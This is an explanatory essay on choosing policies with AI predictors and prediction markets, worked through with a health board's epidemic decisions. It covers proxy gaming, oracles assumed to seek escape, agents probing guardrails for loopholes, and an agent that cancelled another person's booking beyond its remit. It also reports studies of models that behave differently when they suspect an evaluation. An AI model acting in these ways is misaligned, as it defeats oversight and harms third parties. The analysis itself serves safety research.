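A called-off bet counts only if the option wins, which gives traders a reason to make the correction themselves. They should estimate how good the option is likely to be given that it came first. A predictor that answers each question separately also needs no correction if each answer is already the right average given all its information, but real predictors only approximate that average. If a program searches 100,000 plans and follows the best forecast, one large accidental error may be enough to make it choose a terrible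 plan. The safety theorem of Bengio and colleagues does not cover such errors.

### Exploiting the outcome measure

The chosen option can also disappoint even when every forecast is correct. The board's measure is the number of patients in hospital on 1 March. The board could lower it by sending hundreds of sick people home on 28 February and readmitting them on 2 March. A predictor would correctly forecast a low count for this plan, and a search for the lowest count would select it.

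Hubinger and colleagues describe the general problem using an example from earlier work by Paul Christiano and others. A predictor forecasts what a camera pointed at a diamond in a vault will show. If a thief steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, the camera shows the same scene as before. Someone who always picks the action predicted to produce the largest number of happy people could end up with people who only look happy on camera.

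The measured number of patients is M = T + D, where T is the number of people ill enough to need a hospital bed and D is the distortion. Suppose that across 1,000 plans T averages 700, D averages zero, and both vary independently and normally with a standard deviation of 50. M then has a standard deviation of about 71. The lowest of 1,000 counts will on average be 3.24 standard deviations, or about 229 patients, below the mean, so the plan with the lowest count will show about 471 patients. On average, half of that reduction is distortion, and about 585 people really need a bed. If some plans can distort the count by hundreds while none can prevent more than a few dozen cases, nearly all of the winning plan's advantage will be distortion.

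The forecasts of M are already correct, so making them more accurate or shrinking them would not help. The board can ask further questions, such as how many people will return to hospital on 2 March and how many will die at home. This works for distortions that somebody has thought of. But once the program uses the new figures to rank plans, it also searches for plans that distort those figures.

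Hubinger and colleagues think that anyone using a predictor to choose actions directly would probably need access to its latent knowledge, meaning what it represents internally about the world as well as what it expects the camera to show. Bengio and colleagues try to provide some of this access by having the questions distinguish facts from reports. The board could then ask whether the patients had recovered when they left, as well as whether their records would say so. It is difficult to train a predictor to answer the first question because developers can often check only the records. Bengio and colleagues expect the patients' true state to be the simplest explanation for many different records, so the predictor should learn to represent it, but its answers may still omit some of its latent knowledge.

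Board members comparing three options would notice that one option empties the wards for a single night. A program that searches 100,000 plans may show them only the top-ranked plan, perhaps as a long schedule of transfers and discharges in which the important step takes up one line.

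## Restricting the system to options that people propose

A board can write its own options instead of searching a machine-made schedule for a suspicious line. People draw up a short list, and the predictor forecasts the outcome of each option but never adds one. A plan to empty the wards for one night then gets a forecast only if a person proposes it, and that person will know its purpose.

### How much a choice from a list can convey

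Naming one of N options conveys at most log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Longer kinds of answer leave room for much more:

| What the system outputs | Possible outputs | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One of 8 options | 8 | 3 |
| All 8 options, ranked | 40,320 | 15 |
| One of a million options | 1,000,000 | 20 |
| A whole-number percentage for each of 8 options | about 10¹⁶ | 53 |
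| A page of 2,000 letters and spaces | 27²⁰⁰⁰ | 9,500 |

A hostile system could use a page of text to persuade, mislead or threaten its readers. A choice among eight options that the board wrote carries just three bits, so the system can only push the board towards one of them. Forecasting a percentage for each option would let the system send 53 bits, but rounding the percentages to the nearest ten would cut that to 28.

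The number of bits doesn't measure how much damage a predictor can do, because one bit is enough for a catastrophe if one of two options is catastrophic. But if every option is acceptable to the board, even a hostile predictor can do no worse than persuade it to choose the worst one. With the earlier scores for the schools, that would mean 13,000 instead of 11,200.

Armstrong and O'Rourke built their second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, on this idea. They assume that the oracle wants to escape and that some message would persuade somebody to release it. The operators therefore give it a list of permitted answers that contains no such message. In the extreme case, the list is "yes" and "no". Operators who want freer answers can instead permit only messages shorter than the shortest dangerous one, but they may have to guess how long that is.

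A fixed list also prevents the system from choosing how its answer is worded. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that an oracle that aims to give the answer most likely to come true may word it so that it becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy. An answer chosen from a list can still be self-fulfilling, because people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle had said nothing.

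The question "Which research project will succeed?" fails this test if the project that the oracle names gets all the money. The proposed remedy is to fund that project and another one picked at random from the list, and to reward the oracle for how much better its choice does than the random one. Since both projects get money, the funding no longer explains the difference. The comparison is fair only if the oracle's choice gets no other help, such as better staff.

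### What a short menu gives up

A short menu is less likely to contain a misleadingly good plan. If one possible plan in 10,000 lowers the patient count by a trick, eight plans picked at random would include such a plan with a probability of 0.08%, whereas a search through 100,000 plans would find about ten. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues more generally that a large and varied enough set of options is bound to contain some that work against the searcher. It discusses a method called quantilization, which picks at random among good-enough actions from a trusted class. If few of those actions are harmful, a random pick is probably safe, while a search for the most extreme action may select a harmful one. The difficulty is finding a trusted class. City officials could write the list, as long as none of them has a reason to include a bad plan.

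The same restriction also excludes good plans. If the true results of possible plans average 700 patients with a standard deviation of 50, the best of eight random plans leads to about 629 patients and the best of 100,000 to about 480. With perfect forecasts and no tricks, choosing from eight plans instead of 100,000 would therefore leave the city with about 150 more hospital patients. The real difference is probably smaller, since experienced officials do better than random, and part of the apparent gain from a long search comes from error or trickery. But people could not write enough plans to match the long search, because 100,000 plans at one day each would take more than 400 years of full-time work.

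Whoever lists the options also gains power over the result. When one patient counted as much as ten pupils, closing all schools scored best and closing the upper years came second. An official who prefers the second option can make it score best by leaving the first off the list, even if every forecast is honest.

Readers of *Questions about Futarchy* suggested ways to share this power. One proposed creating a market for a policy once a petition for it has enough signatures. Another proposed making the market an extra house of the legislature that could veto bills but not write them. Because a veto alone gives legislators no feedback, that reader suggested that the market could also predict whether a bill would be worth passing without a certain section. A bill with ten sections has 1,024 versions, counting every combination of cuts, so a market that priced them all would in effect be drafting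 the law.

### How a menu turns into a search

Something similar happens when a board consults the predictor repeatedly. Suppose the board submits eight options, takes the one with the best forecast, writes eight variations on it, and continues for ten rounds in total. It has read only 80 options, but the predictor's answers have selected one of 8¹⁰ possible paths, or about a billion. Even if each change looks harmless, the final plan may be one that nobody would have proposed at the start.

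Armstrong and O'Rourke describe the same danger with two oracles. Suppose the operators are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. If they ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second, each could supply half of a dangerous message. The operators can avoid this by checking and rewarding the first half before they ask for the second. For the same reason, an oracle that answers several questions must maximize only the reward for its current answer. A health board can rarely check its forecasts in time, because the March count arrives long after the board has asked its next question.

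The board may also let another AI system write the menu, in which case a machine has done the search even though the menu is short. If that system picks eight plans out of 100,000, its selection involves about 118 bits of choice, and the predictor's choice among the eight adds only three.

Vague options cause a less visible problem. "Reopen the schools safely" could mean many things, and the predictor has to estimate which of them the city would do. If the forecast is surprisingly good, the board will ask what the predictor assumed and will get a plan that no person wrote. An entry such as "do whatever the best AI adviser recommends" counts as one option but puts no limit on what the city might do.

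Explanations can have the same effect even when the options are precise. If the predictor explains that closing the upper years works badly because pupils meet in shopping centres, it has suggested closing the shopping centres. That may be a good idea, but it came from the predictor, so the board can no longer assume that a person has thought it through. Yet if the board refused all explanations, it would have trouble spotting mistakes.

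### Proposers who want a particular answer

People who write options may benefit from them. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a 2026 post on the forum Ethereum Research, argues that a proposer can make a proposal's conditional price a misleading measure of its effect. One way is to hold up the price by buying, like the consultant described earlier. A contractor can do this while proposing a contract that lets it choose whether to deliver, and then do the work only if opposing traders make the price too expensive to hold up. The other methods rely more on what the proposal leaves undecided or on threats it contains.

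A proposer can ask for a decision while an important detail is unsettled. In the post's example, an advertising campaign costs $600,000. It would be worth $1.2 million if it included a promotion by a major exchange, which has a 20% chance, and $100,000 otherwise. Its expected value is

0.2 × $1,200,000 + 0.8 × $100,000 − $600,000 = −$280,000.

But traders expect the campaign to pass mainly if the promotion comes through, so decision selection bias can raise the campaign's price enough to get it approved before news of the promotion arrives.

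Proposers can also keep details secret. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 60% chance that a vague proposal is bad. Betting against it would earn $26,000 if it is bad, but lose $60,000 if the hidden terms are good. The expected loss is $8,400, so the sceptic doesn't bet, even though the proposal is probably bad. Someone with a good proposal may also hide its strengths, in order to buy tokens cheaply before revealing them, so secrecy isn't proof of bad intentions.

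The last method is a threat. A supplier asks for a $500,000 grant that is worth $100,000 to the organisation and promises to withdraw its services if it doesn't get the money. Without the threat, the organisation's tokens would be worth 99 cents if the grant passed and $1 if it failed. The threat lowers the second figure to 96.5 cents, so the grant passes even under a rule that requires a 2% advantage. The prices are correct, since paying is better for the organisation than losing the supplier's services. An organisation known to refuse all such demands would receive fewer of them, but an organisation that always chooses the option with the higher price cannot adopt that policy.

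The post recommends enforceable contracts, markets in which outsiders can bet against a proposal, and random settlement, as discussed above. It also recommends that reviewers reject vague proposals before trading starts and block or penalise threats. The post acknowledges that these reviewers could approve their own harmful proposals and block other people's, but it identifies no other defence against all five methods.

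One commenter thought the problem more theoretical than practical, arguing that holders who see an organisation approve a payment of 1% or 2% of its value would expect more such payments and might sell at a discount of 5% or 10%. The commenter cited the economist David Friedman's argument that people refuse to pay even a small tribute because, once they have paid, nothing limits the next demand. The post's author replied that futarchy keeps a limit, since every new proposal has to pass the same price test. The commenter then argued that approval might still be a sign that the organisation is easy to exploit. If so, the protection against such payments comes from decision selection bias, which other proposers can exploit, and removing the bias would also weaken the protection.

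Replacing the market with an AI predictor would remove the price that proposers can hold up, but the threat would remain, because an honest predictor would correctly forecast that refusing the supplier leads to a worse result.

### Predictors that vet an AI agent's actions

The proposer can also be an AI agent, and a predictor such as the Scientist AI can serve as its guardrail. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of an agent that proposes a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair the flaw, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness. Written criteria then determine whether the patch goes ahead, needs a person's approval or stays on hold.

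Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, work out a cautious version of the threshold. The predictor doesn't know which theory of the world is true, so it keeps a set of plausible ones and uses the most alarming. It rejects action a if

max_τ P(harm | a, τ) > C,

where τ ranges over the plausible theories and C is the highest acceptable risk. They tested this on a simulated agent that chose up to 25 times among ten options with unknown rewards, where too high a reward counted as a fatal explosion. With a wide set of theories, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With a narrow set, it died often. A limit that sounds strict for one action can also be loose for many. If all 25 actions carried a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%.

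The Scientist AI design of Bengio and colleagues instead tests how much a release adds to the risk, compared with withholding it:

Δ = logit P(H | do(release)) − logit P(H | do(withhold)), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Here H is a harm that people have named in advance, and the guardrail blocks the release if Δ reaches a set limit. Raising the risk from 1% to 2% gives a Δ of 0.70. Under this comparison, dangers that exist anyway don't count against a release, but it works only where withholding is the safe choice. A health board in an epidemic has no such default, since people also die if it does nothing. Small increases can add up too. If 100 releases each had a Δ of 0.05, they could together raise the risk from 0.1% to about 13%. Bengio and colleagues therefore say that the whole sequence needs its own check, such as a risk budget that the releases share.

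The agent still chooses everything below the threshold, including which goals to pursue on the way. Lu and Bengio describe an Australian who asked an AI agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system let anyone cancel anyone's reservation, and removed the person at the front of the queue. A guardrail that screened for deaths or serious damage would have allowed this.

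An agent may also keep proposing actions until one gets past the guardrail. If a guardrail misses 1% of harmful actions, and its misses are independent, an agent that submits 100 different harmful actions has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues describe making sure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate as an open problem.

Some designs help the agent revise rejected proposals. In *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a computer-using agent proposes several actions, and a language model predicts which safety rules each would break, immediately or later. The agent picks among those below a risk threshold. If none qualifies, it receives an explanation of the dangers, revises its plan and tries again, up to a fixed number of times. On two benchmarks the system scored above 97.6% for safety, and on one of them it completed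 up to 21.4% more of the work than systems whose guardrails check only the current step. The explanations make the agent more useful, but they also show it what the predictor flags and make the predictor part of the search for a plan.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared forecasts that an agent could ignore with a binding gate. On digital office-style tasks, scored from 0 to 100, they found:

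| Agent | Safety, no forecasts | Safety, advice | Safety, gate | Completion, no forecasts | Completion, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The gate made all four agents safer on these tasks, while advice made two of them less safe. In simulated household tasks, however, three of the four agents completed a smaller share of tasks with confirmed safety when the gate was used. The gate also processed about six times as much text on the digital tasks. The forecasts became less reliable further ahead, where a guardrail would be most useful.

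Some of the safety gains persisted even when Zhao and colleagues corrupted the forecasts, so part of the benefit may come from making the agent reconsider, regardless of what is forecast. In the main comparison, the same model served as both agent and predictor, so the two probably tended to miss the same problems. Using a different predictor with one of the agents did not remove the trade-off between safety and completed work.

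### When the restriction lowers the risk

Before a health board sees any forecasts, it can review the proposed options and remove any that it would regret carrying out if the forecast turned out to be false. A bad predictor can then still harm the city, but only within limits that people have already accepted. The review works only if the options are specific enough to judge and someone without a stake in them has checked what they leave out. The board must also review each new round of options, or a series of small changes will lead outside the range it approved.

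People don't have time to do this for an agent that takes thousands of actions a day, so the threshold has to replace the human judgement that the board relies on. The risk is lower if the agent can't easily find the predictor's mistakes, which is a reason to train the predictor separately and allow few retries. The agent also needs a safe fallback for when the predictor rejects every action.

Sometimes the restriction is dangerous. If every option that people have proposed would leave the city with more patients than beds, the board needs better ideas, and an AI system may be able to suggest them. The board could consider the system's suggestions only after a member of staff has explained them without its help. That would probably catch the overnight discharges hidden in a long schedule, but not a flaw that no person can see.

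## Forecasts for policies that are very unlikely to be adopted

Suppose a health board's usual options would all leave the city short of hospital beds, so a member proposes sealing off the city for a month. The board asks its predictor how many people will die this winter if it seals off the city. A predictor that uses the observational reading of that question must first work out what kind of winter would lead a cautious board to take such a drastic step.

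### What a rare decision reveals

Suppose that once in 1,000 winters a new strain arrives that kills a hundred times as many people as usual. The board would seal off the city with probability 0.05 in such a crisis and 0.000001 in any other winter. In a billion winters:

| | Winters | Winters in which the board seals off the city |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| No crisis | 999,000,000 | 999 |

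The board seals off the city in 50,999 winters, and 50,000 of these are crises. The probability of a crisis given this decision is therefore 50,000 / 50,999, or about 98%, up from 0.1%.

Now suppose that sealing off the city halves deaths in any winter, from 10,000 to 5,000 in a crisis and from 100 to 50 otherwise. The expected number of deaths is then:

| Reading | City sealed off | City open |
|---|---|---|
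| Observational | 4,903 | 109 |
| Interventional | 55 | 110 |

A policy that halves deaths appears to multiply them by 45. The observational forecast also contains almost no information about the policy's effect in an ordinary winter. If sealing off the city doubled ordinary deaths to 200 instead of halving them, the forecast would rise by only 3, to 4,906.

The inference depends on how much likelier the decision is in a crisis, which here is 50,000 times. A policy that was equally unlikely in every winter would reveal nothing. But rare policies leave room for much larger inferences than common ones. For any state of the world H and any option A,

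P(H | A) ≤ P(H) / P(A),

because H and A cannot occur together more often than H occurs. In the lockdown example, the government locked down in half of all futures, so its decision could at most double the probability of anything. The board seals off the city in only about 1 winter in 20,000, so its decision can make some very unlikely events almost certain.

The predictor's inferences also depend on its information about the people deciding. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model told that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. With little information about him, the model may infer that he wanted to be near his family, but if its data show that he grew up in the Bay Area, it may infer that there has been an earthquake. Similarly, the more information a predictor has about the board's caution, the worse the winter it will infer, so improving the predictor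 can make this problem worse.

The board can check for this problem with factual questions. It can ask how likely the board is to seal off the city, how likely a crisis is, and how likely a crisis is if the board seals off the city. Answers of 0.005%, 0.1% and 98% would show that the forecast mostly describes the crisis. A market would have the same problem, since 4,903 is the fair price of a bet on deaths that is called off unless the board seals off the city. Besides, few people would trade on such an unlikely condition.

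### Telling a language model that something has happened

With a language model, there is a further difficulty in stating the condition. Hubinger and colleagues assume that such a model is a pure predictor, which infers what the world must be like for a given text to exist and then predicts how the text continues. They compare the process that turns events into training data to a camera. Developers can't give the model the fact that the city is sealed off. They can only give it something the camera might have recorded, such as a news report about closed roads. Hubinger and colleagues call this an observation conditional, and they discuss three main ways to impose one:

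- Put the report in the prompt, the text that the model has to continue.
- Train the model further on documents from the imagined world, if they are too long for a prompt.
- Reward the model for texts that meet the condition, with a penalty for moving far from its original predictions.

A result by Korbak and others shows when the last method amounts to conditioning. If p(x) is the original probability of a text x, r(x) its reward and β the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of the training is

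p′(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(r(x) / β).

If β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of q(x), a rater's probability that the text x meets the condition, the new probability of x is proportional to p(x) × q(x). Conditioning p on the text meeting the condition gives the same result.

An observation can have several explanations. Hubinger and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and the model wrote that no single solution exists, which is what a reader would probably find in an article with that title. When they labelled the text as a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, it wrote that the report presented a full solution. The label changed which document the model was predicting, but nobody could tell whether the second text was the best solution the model could produce.

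A report that a city has sealed itself off could likewise be true, fictional, or a prompt written to get a forecast. A video with small violations of the laws of physics could be a scene from an animated film. Such explanations become more probable as the reported event becomes less likely. Suppose that somebody makes up a report that this city has been sealed off in 1 winter out of 100,000, and that the city is really sealed off in about 5.1 out of 100,000. The report is then genuine with probability 5.1 / 6.1, or 84%. If the city were really sealed off in only 1 winter out of a million, that probability would be 9%.

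### When another AI is the likeliest author

Hubinger and colleagues worry most about conditions that describe an impressive achievement. A record of an exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly came from two exceptional human players in 1990, but from a computer by 2022. As AI systems improve, the same will be true of more kinds of work, so a model asked for outstanding work will increasingly predict what an AI would write. One article that GPT-3.5 generated about the future of AI ended with a statement that "an AI writer" had written it.

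Suppose the board prompts a model with the title page of a report by a commission that ended an epidemic in a week. Let h be the probability that people would produce such a report, and m the probability that a hostile superintelligence already exists and would fake one. The probability that the report comes from the hostile system is then

m / (m + (1 − m)h).

With m at 1 in 10,000:

| Chance that people would produce the report | Chance that a hostile AI wrote it |
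|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |

The model would then imitate a hostile superintelligence, perhaps by writing a plan designed to manipulate its readers. It only needs to account for the possibility that such a system could exist, even if it isn't one itself and has never seen one in its training data. The table assumes that the hostile system knows what people will ask for and can fake it perfectly. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that this is not fully true, so the formula overstates the real risk.

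Hubinger and colleagues propose several remedies:

- Add more observations, such as reports from several reliable sources, and train on text labelled with its true date and web address. This helps the model to distinguish reality from fiction.
- Describe a world in which powerful AI is less likely, for example because an earthquake has destroyed the main chip factories. This can't reduce the risk below the probability that a hostile AI already exists.
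- Train only on older data, from a time when that probability was lower. The model then knows nothing about recent events.
- Remove all AI-written text from the training data, so that the model learns to predict only human authors. A hostile AI could still get people to write what it wanted.
- Ask for less. The operators start with modest requests, make them gradually more demanding, and stop when the answers no longer improve.

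They found no such remedy for a model that thinks its data may come from a simulation, because anything the operators describe could also happen in a simulation. They conclude that careful conditioning might safely produce work up to the level some group of people could achieve, but not beyond it. Asking for less is also risky, because other developers may build something dangerous while the careful ones wait.

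These remedies are better suited to obtaining research than policy forecasts. A proof is still correct if its imagined author lived after an earthquake, but a city that hasn't had an earthquake has little use for a forecast of how many hospital patients there would be after one. A forecast that is only a number does, however, give a hostile author little room to manipulate the board.

### Models trained as assistants

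A language model is closest to a pure predictor before its developers train it to be an assistant. In that training, they reward answers that people or other models rate highly. Hubinger and colleagues considered it plausible but uncertain that the resulting model is still a predictor, conditioned on text that gets high ratings. It might instead be an agent that pursues high ratings or some other goal. Even if it is a predictor, the developers can't tell exactly what it is predicting, because a helpful AI and an AI pretending to be helpful would earn the same rewards. Assistants also tend to give a narrower range of answers than pure conditioning would produce.

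An assistant asked about an improbable policy may therefore treat "suppose the board seals off the city" as an ordinary hypothetical and give a figure for a normal winter, or it may conclude that the question is a test. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). Such suspicions can be wrong. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) that an earlier model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that real people were simulated.

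Some evidence suggests that these suspicions change what models do. Anthropic, which develops Claude, examined the internal states of Mythos 5.2 during behavioural audits. In 43% of transcripts, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. But cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the company gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment on this effect. When peralice told Claude Fable 5.2 that its environment was part of a benchmark, the share of runs in which it cheated fell from 34% to 7%, compared with a fall from 57% to 53% for the previous version.

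These experiments measured how models behave on tasks, so they don't show whether suspicion makes forecasts worse. But they give the board a reason to ask the same question in several wordings and check whether the answers agree.

### Asking what the policy would cause

On the interventional reading, the decision is not evidence of a crisis, so the probability of a crisis stays at 0.1% and the correct forecast is 55 deaths. That figure is hard to know because hardly any city has ever sealed itself off in an ordinary winter. Records of 10,000 similar cities over 100 winters would contain about 50 cases of a city sealing itself off in a crisis and only one in an ordinary winter.

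The adjustment formula requires the expected number of deaths in a sealed city for each kind of winter. With only one city sealed in an ordinary winter, the estimate for ordinary winters is little more than a guess. If no board ever sealed a city in an ordinary winter, no amount of such data would provide an estimate. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight criticizes people who think markets can "conjure causal relationships from thin air, almost for free". Rewording a question to a predictor doesn't supply the missing causal information either.

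The predictor has to extrapolate from related evidence, which may include how infections spread, what happened in sealed cities during crises, and how smaller travel restrictions worked in ordinary winters. This evidence may be enough for a good forecast, but any of it can mislead. For example, people who obey a travel ban when they are afraid of a new strain may evade it when they aren't. The board also can't judge the predictor by its past record on such questions, because nobody has observed the answers.

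Residents would make the same inference as an observational predictor. If soldiers close the roads in an ordinary winter, many people will conclude that the board knows about something terrible. They may empty the shops, crowd into hospitals with mild symptoms or try to slip out at night. The policy causes this alarm, so a correct interventional forecast has to include its effects. The figure of 55 holds only if the alarm kills nobody or the halving of deaths already includes them. The board should therefore specify in its question what it will tell the public.

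### Adding background conditions

The board could also describe the winter in more detail, stating that only the usual strain is circulating and that the wards are half full. If these details rule out a crisis, the observational forecast falls from 4,903 deaths to about 50.

But ruling out one explanation for a strange decision makes others more likely. Suppose that half of the one-in-a-million chance of sealing off the city without a crisis comes from winters in which somebody has deceived the board with false data. If the board seals off the city and there is no crisis, the chance that it has been deceived is 50%. A deceived board may be making other bad decisions at the same time, and the forecast will include their effects.

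The extra detail also makes the report more likely to be fabricated. The board seals off the city without a crisis in only 0.1 winters out of 100,000. If someone making up a report can as easily include "no new strain" as leave it out, fabricated reports still appear in 1 winter out of 100,000. The chance that the report is genuine then falls from 84% to 9%, so a pure predictor would mostly be continuing a piece of fiction.

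Supplying a dull reason for the event works better than denying the dramatic one. Suppose a landslide blocks every road into the city for a month, which happens in 1 winter out of 10,000 and has nothing to do with infections. Learning of the landslide leaves the probability of a crisis at 0.1%, and the report is genuine with probability 10/11, or about 91%. However, a landslide differs from the policy because it also stops deliveries of medicine and nobody resents the board for it. The board needs a cause that is believable, unrelated to the outcome and similar in its effects to the policy, and for many policies no such cause exists.

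### Moving to the policy in small steps

A drastic policy may look less strange as the last of several moderate ones. The board could ask what happens if it advises against travel, then what happens if it also checks travellers at the roadside, and so on until it closes the roads. Suppose there are five steps, and each is 8.7 times as likely in a crisis as otherwise, given the steps before it. An observational predictor that takes account of every step so far would give these probabilities:

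| The board has | Probability of a crisis |
|---|---|
| Done nothing unusual | 0.1% |
| Advised against travel | 0.9% |
| Checked travellers at the roadside | 7% |
| Required tests for travellers | 40% |
| Put all arrivals in quarantine | 85% |
| Closed the roads | 98% |

No single step looks very surprising, but the result is the same as before, because 8.7 to the fifth power is about 50,000. Conditional probabilities depend on all the information the predictor has been given, regardless of the order in which it arrived.

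Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar problem with asking a model for research. An operator might ask for a year's worth of work, give it back to the model as if it already existed, and ask for another year's worth. A year's worth of research is less likely to appear overnight than over a year, so each round makes the imagined world less likely. If each round has a 1 in 10 chance of happening without a hostile AI, four rounds have a 1 in 10,000 chance, the level at which a hostile AI was as likely an author as people in the earlier table. Hubinger and colleagues recommend splitting the work into separate requests that are each fairly likely. But if each request independently has a 1% chance of producing a hostile AI's text, an operator who makes 100 requests should expect one such text.

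The board could do the same by asking about each travel measure separately, as an addition to its current policy, and adding up the effects. Forecasters would no longer have strong reason to infer a crisis, but the total would miss how the measures work together. If five roads lead into the city, closing any one may prevent no infections, because travellers will use the other four. The five forecast effects would then add up to zero, even if closing all five roads would halve deaths.

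The board can also actually take the steps and ask for a new forecast after each one. It then knows what kind of winter it is in and has some data about how people respond. But a board in an epidemic may not have time for this, and the last step still goes beyond anything it has observed.

### Asking about a randomised trial

The board could instead ask for a forecast of the results of an imagined experiment in which a lottery decides which of 100 cities to seal off. Comparing the sealed cities with the open ones would show the policy's effect.

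But the trial is itself an improbable event. Suppose governments are 1,000 times as likely to run one in a crisis as in an ordinary winter. Learning that there is a trial then raises the probability of a crisis from 0.1% to 50%:

| | Sealed cities | Open cities | Lives saved per city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial forecast | 2,525 deaths | 5,050 deaths | 2,525 |
| Average over all winters | 55 deaths | 110 deaths | 55 |

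The trial forecast correctly favours sealing off the cities, but it overstates the number of lives saved by a factor of 46. A board that weighed those lives against a month of lost trade could still make the wrong choice. Using percentages would help, because the policy halves deaths in every winter. But if the policy worked only in a crisis, the trial forecast would still show a reduction of almost 50%, and a board in an ordinary winter would expect a benefit that didn't exist. The board should therefore specify the kind of winter, which again raises the difficulties of adding background conditions.

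A real lottery avoids most of this. Suppose the board publicly commits every autumn to a draw with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ordering it to seal off the city. Because everyone knows about the commitment, an order from the draw is not evidence of a crisis, and the forecast given that order is 55 deaths. The board has to ask what happens if the draw orders it to seal off the city. If it asks only what happens "if we seal off the city", the predictor also has to consider winters in which the board does so in response to a crisis. With the earlier probabilities, the chance of a crisis would then be about 5%, and the forecast would be 290 deaths.

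Hubinger and colleagues suggest a similar draw for getting forecasts that nobody will read, and they note that a predictor may allow for the possibility that somebody has tampered with the draw. The board must also be willing to obey it. If the predictor expects the board to ignore an order to seal off a healthy city, a winter in which the board obeys is again probably one with a crisis.
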